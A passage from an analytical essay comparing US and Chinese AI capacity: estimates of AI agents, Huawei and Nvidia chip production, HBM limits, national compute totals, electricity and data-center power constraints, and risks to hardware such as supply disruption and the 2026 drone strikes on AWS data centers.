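The last assumption matters most, and it has little to do with chips. The METR figures seem the better guide because they measure tokens per piece of finished work, but they cover only software. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a human translator's thoughts. Dividing the compute by the processing power of a human brain instead would give OpenAI the equivalent of only about 100,000 workers.

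The estimate also covers only tasks that AI can do. Seven million AI workers can't replace seven million employees if every employee's job includes something the model can't do.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute reached 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. With 1.7 million H100-equivalents and everything else unchanged, the estimate of 7 million workers would rise to about 11 million.

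A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a similar estimate for the whole world. They started with the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They used expected HBM shipments between 2025 and 2027 to work out how many GB300-equivalent chips the industry could produce, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models. Because agents don't sleep or take weekends off, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

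The choice of model makes an even bigger difference. If the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could support about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many as with a frontier model. DeepSeek V4 Pro is months behind the frontier, but for work it can do, choosing it could raise the number of agents by more than B's sevenfold advantage in compute does. Some of this difference may come from the method, though, because the calculation relies partly on what an hour of agent work costs. If that cost includes a profit margin, the chips could run more frontier agents than estimated.

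These figures also hold only if all the chips run agents all the time. Developers need many of them for training and experiments, and others will sit unused until their data centers are finished. For their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. That share would support 7 to 34 million frontier agents.

The totals are worldwide. If China had a tenth of the hardware, it could run 3 to 17 million frontier agents, or about 190 million agents using DeepSeek's model. China had 4.95 million active agents in 2026 and could have 197 million by 2030, according to TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026). An active agent may work for only a few minutes a day, so far fewer than 197 million would need to run at once.

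The philosopher Toby Ord points out that all of these numbers shrink if each task needs more inference. If each task needs 100 times as much, the same chips can run only one-hundredth as many copies, and OpenAI's 7 million AI workers would become 70,000. Developers now get some of their best results by letting models reason for longer, which uses more inference. A country that reaches a new ability this way may be able to run very few workers that have it, while a rival with more chips could run many more as soon as it caught up. This strengthens the case for deployment capacity.

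The amount of inference per task has been rising. Quartz (2026) reports that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found agents use 1,000 times more tokens on coding tasks than models use for ordinary code reasoning and chat. The number of copies that can run won't fall by the same factor, because an agent's tokens come mostly from the cache and cost less than new ones. An agent may also do an afternoon's work where a chatbot answers one question. The cost of any given ability also keeps falling, so a task that takes a great deal of inference in its first year may be cheap two years later.

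### What Huawei and Nvidia can make

China increasingly depends on Huawei for AI chips. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia will make 5.9 million.

| Expected output in 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
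|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 4x |
| Arithmetic, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26x |
| Bandwidth, in H100s | about 1.15 million | about 21 million | about 18x |

The bandwidth figures are rough. Huawei's figure comes from multiplying Epoch AI's production estimate for each type of chip by that chip's bandwidth, and Nvidia's figure comes from Epoch AI's comparison of the two companies. They suggest that Huawei's shortfall is smaller for running models than for training them, but still very large. Comparing only the number of chips understates the shortfall, because Nvidia's best chip in volume production, the B300, does almost seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950.

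Google, like Nvidia, is an American supplier of AI chips. Its chips added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei is expected to make in the whole year.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes that the Ascend 950DT, the version with fast memory, costs about $20,000 and that a B300 costs about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. But it has twice the bandwidth at twice the price, so bandwidth per dollar is about the same for both chips. For decode, a Chinese company might therefore get nearly as much for its money as an American one. This is uncertain, because there is no authoritative price for the 950DT and because Nvidia's more mature software gets more out of its chips.

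The price comparison also applies to only a small part of Huawei's output. Epoch AI expects about 320,000 of the 1.5 million chips to be 950DTs. Half will be 950PRs, which use slower, more plentiful memory and have 40% of the 950DT's bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where memory speed matters less, and saves its HBM for the chips that do decode.

This explains some of the confusion about how good Huawei's chips are. Tom's Hardware estimates that the 950PR has 2.8 times the performance of the H20, but that comparison depends on a number format the H20 doesn't support. The H20 also has about two and a half times the 950PR's bandwidth, so the older American chip should be faster for decode.

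HBM is scarce everywhere. The four largest American designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. American export controls have also restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024. Before the controls took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled HBM and HBM made by Chinese companies, mainly the memory manufacturer CXMT. In 2026, Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000 Ascend chips.

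CXMT is growing fast. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expects it to start 100,000 wafers of HBM a month by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But Nvidia's chips are improving at the same time. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's advantage over what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two parts, the amount of usable memory and the arithmetic that goes with each gigabyte:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
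- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China will have closed most of the gap in memory by 2028, but its chips will do much less with each gigabyte than Nvidia's. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's supplier, TSMC, can. Nvidia's advantage in bandwidth will fall from 71x in 2026 to 32x in 2028.

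Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, mostly by putting more silicon into each package. In 2030 it plans to start stacking layers of processor on top of each other, about two years after Nvidia. Epoch AI also modeled an optimistic scenario in which China makes 18 times as much HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about a seventh of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output that year.

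Forecasts four years out can easily be wrong, and Huawei has some advantages that a count of chips doesn't capture. It connects far more chips into a single system than Nvidia does, with up to 8,192 planned for late 2026 against 72 in an Nvidia rack. Large systems suit models that split their weights into many "experts" and use only a few for each token, because each chip has to hold and run fewer experts. But in a system that big, distant chips communicate more slowly than neighboring ones, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this reduces performance. Better software could also help a lot, since the choice of software for running models can change performance more than tenfold on identical chips. Huawei could plausibly get two or three times as much performance out of its chips, but that would be far from enough to close a 26-fold gap.

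### How much compute each country has

A country's total also includes the chips it bought in earlier years and the ones it rents. ChinaTalk tried to count everything that Chinese organizations could use:

| Source of China's compute | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips, bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Foreign chips, smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
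| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips outside China, rented or used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A companion article in ChinaTalk worked backward from the amount of AI work that Chinese companies do and also reached 2.8 million. Both articles acknowledge that they involve a lot of guesswork, so the match offers only limited reassurance. For example, news of a single case of smuggling $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips raised the estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

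Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median for smuggled chips, 660,000, and says this would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million is higher mostly because it counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, in Malaysia for example. The two totals nearly agree if rented chips are left out, since ChinaTalk's legal and Chinese-made chips plus Epoch AI's smuggled ones also come to 2 million.

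The size of the American lead also depends on how China's chips are counted. Epoch AI tracks chips through customs records and finds that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of seven to one. IFP, an American think tank, puts the American share at roughly 75%. If total sales up to the end of 2025 were about 20 million H100-equivalents, the United States had about 14 million. That is only about five times the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk thinks China can use. ChinaTalk's full range of estimates gives a ratio between three to one and eight to one.

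Rented compute could also grow quickly. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were available for anyone to rent. A foreign government can cut off rented compute, but until then it works as well as owned compute.

The country's total compute doesn't show how much its best developers have. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, almost as many as all of China.

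These totals soon go out of date. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the compute of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up about 60% of all the compute ever sold, so the ratio between the two countries' totals soon moves toward the ratio between their newest purchases.

IFP estimates that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on which number format is used to compare the chips. With unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200, that advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. China's future capacity therefore depends much more on whether it can buy American chips than on anything Huawei is likely to do before 2030.

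### Signs of a shortage

If chips limit the use of AI, companies should be turning customers away or charging them more. In China, Moonshot halted new subscriptions and DeepSeek set a high price for its stronger model. American companies have run short of compute too. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has reduced what its customers can use during peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. IFP reports that the big American cloud companies say they lack the compute to meet demand, and that they face growing delays on their orders for Nvidia's newest chips.

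The shortage is also affecting chip designers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia plans to give its flagship 2027 chip less memory than it had intended because memory has become so expensive and hard to get.

Both sides can be short of chips without being equally constrained. Companies run short when demand grows faster than they can add chips, however many they started with. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for inference grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people want may grow about tenfold. If every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as those at Apple or Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB200s and GB300s could produce 500 million per second if all the inputs were long.

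Demand measured in tokens is hard to interpret because some of the growth comes from cheap, small models and some from longer prompts. Li and Bye think the shortage could turn into a glut if demand doesn't keep up with the chips on order. But for now, a company in either country that got more chips would probably have customers to use them.

DeepSeek has had more success running models on Chinese chips than training them. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. But in December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Serving users on Huawei's chips leaves more of DeepSeek's Nvidia chips free for training.

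## Whether electricity can make up for weaker chips

China can't make or buy nearly as many good AI chips as the United States, but it has much more electricity. It generated about 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, more than two and a half times what the United States uses in a year. If China could make up for weaker chips by running more of them and paying for the extra power, chip counts would overstate its disadvantage in compute.

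### What a data center needs besides chips

A data center needs power plants to generate its electricity and transmission lines to carry it to the region. It also needs a grid connection, which a utility usually grants only after studying whether the local lines can handle the load. Transformers and other equipment lower the voltage in stages, from hundreds of thousands of volts on the lines to about one volt at the chip. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so the site also needs chillers or cooling towers.

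Epoch AI keeps a directory of 99 large AI data centers, whose computers can draw a total of 15.7 gigawatts (GW). Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 20.4 GW, almost twice New York City's peak demand. The sites typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. AI chips account for only about 40% of the power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

A country's yearly total of electricity is a poor guide to how much power a particular site can get by a particular date. A data center needs its power in one place and at nearly every hour, including the hottest afternoon of the year. American generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. But the capacity that grid operators can count on at peak times hasn't grown and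 may have shrunk, because wind and solar farms have replaced coal plants. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts a gigawatt of coal as 0.84 GW of dependable capacity and a gigawatt of solar as only 0.13 GW, so replacing a coal plant's dependable capacity takes about six and a half times as many gigawatts of solar.

The same discount applies to China's additions. China connected 429 GW of new capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, and 83% of the increase was wind and solar, the analyst Caroline Wang told Delaware Valley Journal. But it also added 54 GW of coal and gas plants, more than the United States added from all sources.

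Chinese developers seem unworried about electricity supply. After touring the country's AI hubs in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma wrote that "people treated energy availability as a given," Fortune (2025) reported.

### How much extra power weaker chips use

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on each building, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. They left out buildings with hardly any cooling equipment. In other buildings, the fans appeared with colored "ghosts", a sign that the blades were turning. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate that the data center held about 105,000 Ascend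 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.

According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, this comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts (MW) of IT power. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 18 times the compute on just over seven times the power.

| System | IT or system power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger (data center) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |
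| Colossus 2 (data center) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 kW |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (one system) | 559 kW | about 300 | 1.8 kW |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 (one rack) | 145 kW | about 180 | 0.8 kW |

Horinger uses about 2.5 times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same amount of compute. The estimate of Horinger's compute is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The ratio is probably more reliable, because if the site has fewer chips than Cottier and Bye estimate, it should also use less power. Comparing individual systems, which doesn't require satellite images, gives a similar result.

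The Huawei system in that comparison, CloudMatrix 384, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. Each does about a third as much arithmetic as one of Nvidia's chips, but the system has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack. In total it performs about 300 quadrillion operations per second, against 180 quadrillion for the rack, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System* (2025). Connecting so many chips also takes power. Patel, Nishball and Xie count 14 optical transceivers per chip, which turn electrical signals into light and back, in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025).

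Patel and colleagues found that CloudMatrix uses 2.6 times as much power per unit of arithmetic as Nvidia's rack, while *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, from Tom's Hardware, gives a ratio of 2.3. The gap is smaller for memory. CloudMatrix uses 1.8 times as much power per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.1 times as much per unit of memory capacity. Memory matters more for running models than for training them, so Huawei's power disadvantage is smaller when it runs them.

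The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a 2.5-fold gap equals a little under three years of improvement. Huawei's next building at Horinger won't close the gap. Epoch AI expects it to add about 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW by early 2028, or 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent. That is more power per H100-equivalent than the existing buildings use, but Epoch AI assumes the new building will hold Ascend 950DTs, which are better at reading memory than at arithmetic.

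### What China's electricity can buy

A million H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency would draw 2.1 GW. Running all year, they would use about 18 billion kilowatt-hours, or 0.2% of what China generated in 2025. Cooling would add a little.

China could power far more than that. The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With chips as inefficient as Horinger's, that much compute would draw 29 GW, or about 38 GW with cooling. Running continuously, it would use only about 3% of China's electricity. The coal and gas plants that China added in 2024 could meet that demand if they supplied nothing else.

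China has too few AI chips to use its spare electricity. All the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would together draw less than 2 GW. More electricity wouldn't help Huawei make more of them, because it lacks high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking machines. Spare power does let a country get more out of the chips it has. The country can keep old chips running after an American company short of power would have replaced them, and it can join weak chips into large systems like Huawei's CloudMatrix.

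Horinger seems to have room for more chips than it holds. The cooling equipment on its four AI buildings could support 286 MW of computers, but Epoch AI expects only 216 MW when all four are open, because only about 76% of the racks in the area reportedly contain equipment. A chip shortage or slow installation could explain the empty racks. A lack of customers seems unlikely, since Huawei couldn't meet demand for its AI chips in China and put off global sales as a result (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Each of Huawei's newer Atlas clusters uses up a lot of that scarce supply, because it joins as many as 15,488 chips, about 40 times as many as CloudMatrix.

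China can ignore the inefficiency of its chips partly because it has so few of them. If it had as many as American companies hope to have, its surplus of power would look smaller. To match 100 GW of American data centers as efficient as Colossus 2, China would need about 250 GW of data centers as efficient as Horinger. Running those data centers constantly would take about a fifth of the electricity China generated in 2025. The actual share would probably be lower, because Huawei's chips should be more efficient by the time China has so many, and the grid will be larger.

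### Whether power limits the United States

CSIS calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, meaning that more chips wouldn't help without more power. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, developers face waits of up to seven years for electricity. In 2025, according to CSIS, the big cloud companies couldn't get enough power to run the chips they already had. Developers care most about "speed-to-power", the time it takes to get electricity to a site, and far less about the price. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap" with China. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports a similar warning from Goldman Sachs.

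Epoch AI took the other side in a December 2025 essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* It argues that companies already spend so much on chips that they can afford expensive ways of getting power. They can buy their own gas turbines, install solar panels with batteries, or agree to use less power when the grid is under strain.

The costs support this argument. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts a 1 GW data center at about $30 billion, including $20 billion for chips, and a gas plant big enough to run it at $3.5 billion. If chips lose their value evenly over five years, the chips lose $4 billion in a year of waiting for a grid connection. The gas plant therefore pays for itself if it gets the data center running about ten and a half months sooner, before counting the revenue from those months.

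Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running AI. If a data center and its chips last five years, then

yearly cost per H100-equivalent = K / 5 + 8,760 × w × p

Here K is the cost per H100-equivalent of building the data center and filling it with chips, w is the average power draw in kilowatts, p is the price of a kilowatt-hour, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated that the site had cost $35.8 billion for 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or about $32,200 each. With 30% overhead and chips that use 70% of their capacity on average, w is about 0.77 kW. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays, each H100-equivalent costs about $6,440 a year for the buildings and equipment plus $540 for electricity.

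That makes electricity about 8% of the total, leaving out staff, repairs and interest. The New Street Research estimate, which compares the electricity bill with the loss of value on chips and servers, implies about 12%. If power from its own turbines cost a company twice as much, its total costs would rise by only about a tenth, which is worth paying to open a year earlier when customers are waiting.

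When xAI faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis, it rented portable gas generators, which cost far more to run than a large power plant. CSIS uses this example to show how much companies will pay for speed, but the example also shows that a company with enough money can get power without waiting for the grid. CSIS and Epoch AI disagree less than their headlines suggest, because CSIS's evidence is mostly about the grid, while Epoch AI counts any source of power a company can buy.

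Buying turbines was harder than Epoch AI's argument suggests. According to CSIS, the big manufacturers had orders stretching past 2028, so a new order was unlikely to produce electricity before 2030. But according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), the shortage was much easier to overcome than many people feared. Other suppliers stepped in, such as Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and Wärtsilä, which makes large piston engines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to run well over half of new American data centers from 2028.

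Solar power is another quick option. Developers can bring a solar project online in 18 to 24 months, while most other sources take three to 15 years from conception to operation, according to the Kleinman Center, an energy policy center at the University of Pennsylvania. But solar projects need batteries or gas plants to supply power at night.

Data centers could also connect to the grid sooner if they used power flexibly. Utilities plan for every customer drawing its maximum at once, so they ask for expensive upgrades before connecting a data center, according to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*. A data center that promised to cut its use during peak hours would need fewer upgrades, but CSIS notes that no framework rewards large users for cutting demand when power is scarce. Flexibility also suits training better than deployment, because a company can pause a training run for a few hours but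 needs batteries or spare chips elsewhere to keep serving customers during peak hours.

### What happened in 2026

Colossus 2 shows how quickly a company can add power when it is willing to pay. Workers began clearing land in February 2025. The site had 239 MW of IT power by October and 946 MW by June 2026. xAI put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the site reached 170 MW almost three years later. China's abundant electricity clearly didn't give Horinger a head start, but Huawei may have been waiting for chips, so this isn't a fair test of how fast China can build.

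SpaceX has 3.6 GW more under construction and plans about 13 GW in 2027, according to Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*. They think the 2027 plan is possible and have already identified more than 9 GW of it. For comparison, the world's AI data centers had a total capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025.

The grid is growing too, but more slowly than demand for electricity. Developers plan to add a record 86 GW of generating capacity in the United States in 2026, according to pv magazine USA (2026). The organization that oversees the North American grid's reliability expects summer peak demand to rise by 224 GW over the next decade.

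That forecast may be far too low. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centers to add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030. If the additions rise steadily between those figures, they will total about 260 GW over five years, more than the official forecast for all new demand over ten. Unless the data center forecast is much too high, a large part of that power will have to come from outside the public grid. According to the University of Houston, utilities increasingly require the largest data center companies to bring their own power, or a firm contract for it, before connecting them.

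Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* explains how power markets spread the cost of new demand. The price at any moment depends on the most expensive plant the grid needs, and every plant receives that price. If a new data center forces the grid to use a more expensive plant, everyone who buys from that market pays more. Grid operators also pay plants to be available in future years. In 2025, the grid operator PJM couldn't buy enough of this capacity to meet the demand it expected, Works in Progress reports. High capacity prices have put more pressure on customers, according to the Kleinman Center.

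A higher electricity price matters little to a company that spends 8% of its budget on electricity, but it matters much more to nearby households. AI companies can outbid these households for power, but the households can vote and fight new projects, which weakens the argument that the companies can simply pay. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. The share who told Pew that data centers are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer.

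Jamison (2026) predicts in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers* that the November 2026 elections will delay some data center projects and move others. Jamison expects that developers will choose worse locations and wait longer for electricity, which will make AI more expensive, and that some states will lose investment to others. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, wants data centers and consumers to share the cost of a larger grid fairly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Leadership Hinges on Grid Expansion as Power Costs Rise*.

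So far, difficulty getting power has delayed American companies and raised their costs, but it hasn't stopped them from building. Sales of AI chips keep growing 2.5-fold a year, and most of the chips go to the United States, which would be odd if buyers couldn't power them.

### Which runs out first

In the Stanford formula, whichever is scarcer, power or chips, sets the limit. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home, not counting the chips it rents abroad. Even if all of them were as inefficient as Horinger's, they would draw less than 4 GW, so a shortage of chips will limit China long before a shortage of electricity does.

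The United States is much closer to both limits. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 would draw about 19 GW before cooling. If three-quarters of them go to the United States, those chips would need about 19 GW with cooling included. That is nearly all of the 21 GW that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centers to add that year. The same 21 GW also has to cover Google's chips and all other computing. The comparison is rough because companies don't install chips as soon as they buy them, but it helps explain why American companies complain about shortages of both chips and power.

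Electricity could become a tighter limit than chips if chip production keeps growing faster than the electricity supply. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) starts from a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. Another tenfold increase would bring them to 500 GW by 2035, when they would need more electricity than all American customers buy today.

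But the starting figure looks too low. If the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, it had more than 20 GW, so growth to 50 GW would be much less than tenfold. Still, the forecast by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues implies the trouble could come even sooner. The 260 GW of new data centers, running at 70% of capacity, would use about 40% as much electricity as the country uses now. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so Horton is probably right that companies need to invest in them well before the 2030s.

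If the United States ran short of power, American chips wouldn't necessarily sit idle, because companies could install them in other countries. The companies would then depend on foreign governments for power and for the safety of the buildings that house the chips.

A power shortage would also make better algorithms more valuable. A model that needs half as many calculations for a task uses roughly half as much electricity. In the thought experiment, if country B could power only half of its chips, its sevenfold advantage in compute would shrink to 3.5 times. Country A's lead in algorithms is equivalent to having 1.7 to 5.2 times the compute, so toward the upper end of that range, A could do at least as much work as B.

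### Whether cheap power wins once models are interchangeable

If several models can do a job equally well, customers will choose the cheapest. One prediction is that the country with the cheapest electricity will then win, which would favor China. Something similar happened with aluminum. Electricity makes up around a third of the cost of smelting it, so companies build smelters where power is cheap.

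Electricity is a much smaller share of the cost of AI. Even if electricity were free in China, that would save only about $540 of the $6,980 that an H100-equivalent costs per year at Colossus 2. The saving would disappear if China's chips and buildings cost just 9% more for the same amount of compute. Huawei's chips cost several times as much as Nvidia's for the same amount of arithmetic.

China also needs more electricity for the same work. At Horinger's efficiency, its power would have to cost less than 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for its electricity bill to be lower than an American one at 8 cents. The prediction is closer to right for decode, where Huawei's chips offer about as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's. If they use 1.8 times as much power per unit of bandwidth, as CloudMatrix does, China would have lower costs with power below about 4.4 cents. Even then, it would save at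 most about 8% of the total cost.

Cheap power would matter more if chips became much cheaper. If the chips and buildings cost a quarter as much, electricity would make up about 25% of the cost at Colossus 2, close to its share of the cost of making aluminum. A glut of chips might lower prices that far. But China would benefit only if it could buy those chips or make enough of its own. Its chips would also have to become more efficient, or the extra power they use would cancel much of the saving.

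## Keeping deployed AI secure and under control

Chips and electricity limit how much AI a country can run. The country can rely on that capacity only if the machines keep working, rivals can't copy the models on them, and no other government can switch the machines off. The thought experiment assumed all three conditions. Country B's sevenfold advantage would be worth much less if half of its chips were in a country that might side with A.

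### If the supply of chips stopped

The United States leads in compute, but it depends on other countries for much of the hardware. TSMC manufactures the processors for Nvidia's AI chips. It has begun production in Arizona, but most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan, which China claims. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory produced outside China. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest features on chips. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) argues that control over such bottlenecks can give states and companies power that doesn't come directly from military superiority.

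Replacing one of these suppliers would take years, partly because much of what they know isn't written down. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Heim pointed out that stealing ASML's blueprints isn't enough to copy its machines. In the chip industry, new employees learn from experienced technicians and refine their methods through test runs.

China controls a bottleneck too. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and chipmaking equipment. Schneider and Ottinger reported in *EMERGENCY POD* (2025) that China claimed authority over the entire AI chip supply chain, even outside its borders. China then suspended the controls as part of a trade truce. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the legal framework remained intact and advised companies to prepare for the controls to return.

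A war over Taiwan could stop the supply of new chips, but the installed ones would keep running. Marciniak notes that AI chips lose value quickly compared with fiber-optic cables, partly because more efficient chips replace them. If nobody could buy better chips, operators would keep the old ones until they broke. If a fraction f of the chips fails for good each year, the share still working after t years is

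(1 − f)^t

If 10% of chips fail each year, 73% still work after three years and 59% after five. If 20% fail each year, the figures are 51% and 33%. Better algorithms could more than make up for these losses on existing tasks. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the 90% of chips left after one year can do 2.7 times as much of the same work as before. A bank that already used AI wouldn't have to stop, though it might struggle to find capacity for new uses.

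A lead over a rival is less durable, because the rival may still be making chips. Suppose Taiwan had stopped all shipments at the end of 2025. The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents, China had about 1.8 million on its own territory, and Huawei expected to make 880,000 more in 2026. If a tenth of each country's chips failed every year and the United States got no replacements, the date when China caught up would depend on Huawei's output:

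| Huawei's yearly output after 2026 | China overtakes the United States |
|---|---|
| Doubles each year, reaching about 15 million in 2030 (Epoch AI's optimistic scenario) | 2029 |
| Grows by half each year | 2030 |
| Stays at 880,000 | 2034 |

So a lead of almost eight to one would last three to nine years without replacement chips. It would probably last close to nine years or longer, because American factories would make some chips and a war would probably disrupt Chinese production too.

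### Attacks on data centers

Data centers can't move and are too big to hide. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centers, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon's data centers have guards, fences and cameras, but those are meant to stop intruders, as Chan noted in *Iran's revenge* (2026).

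Amazon splits each region into at least three zones with separate power and cooling, so that the region can survive the loss of one. But the zones are all within 100 kilometers of each other, and the drones knocked out two of the three in the Emirates. Several large banks, two payments companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruptions. In Bahrain, the drone landed near the data center and caused a local power failure that took a zone offline. Outside the Gulf, the strikes had little effect.

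Amazon warned at the time that recovery would be slow, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In April, Bahrain lost a second zone and the whole region went offline. In September, Amazon admitted that it couldn't restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones, as Markovic reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere.

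AI companies might find it harder to move their work to other data centers. Amazon's customers could move because other regions had spare servers, but AI chips are so scarce that companies have been limiting use and turning away subscribers. Work from a destroyed AI data center would have to displace other work. AI capacity is also concentrated in a few places: Colossus 2 alone accounts for about 8% of the computing power, measured in gigawatts, at the 99 large AI data centers in Epoch AI's directory.

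Spreading chips over more sites would reduce the damage from any one attack. This is easier for running models than for training them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as hard to move because thousands of chips have to work in step, and running models as somewhat easier because operators can run copies in several places. But every extra site needs its own grid connection, which is hard to get in the United States.

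Moving chips to a safer country is another option, and the strikes have made the Gulf look like a worse place to put them. OpenAI had planned to take 20% of a 5 GW complex in Abu Dhabi. By September 2026 it still hadn't signed a lease, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by MSN. The war may not be the only reason for the delay.

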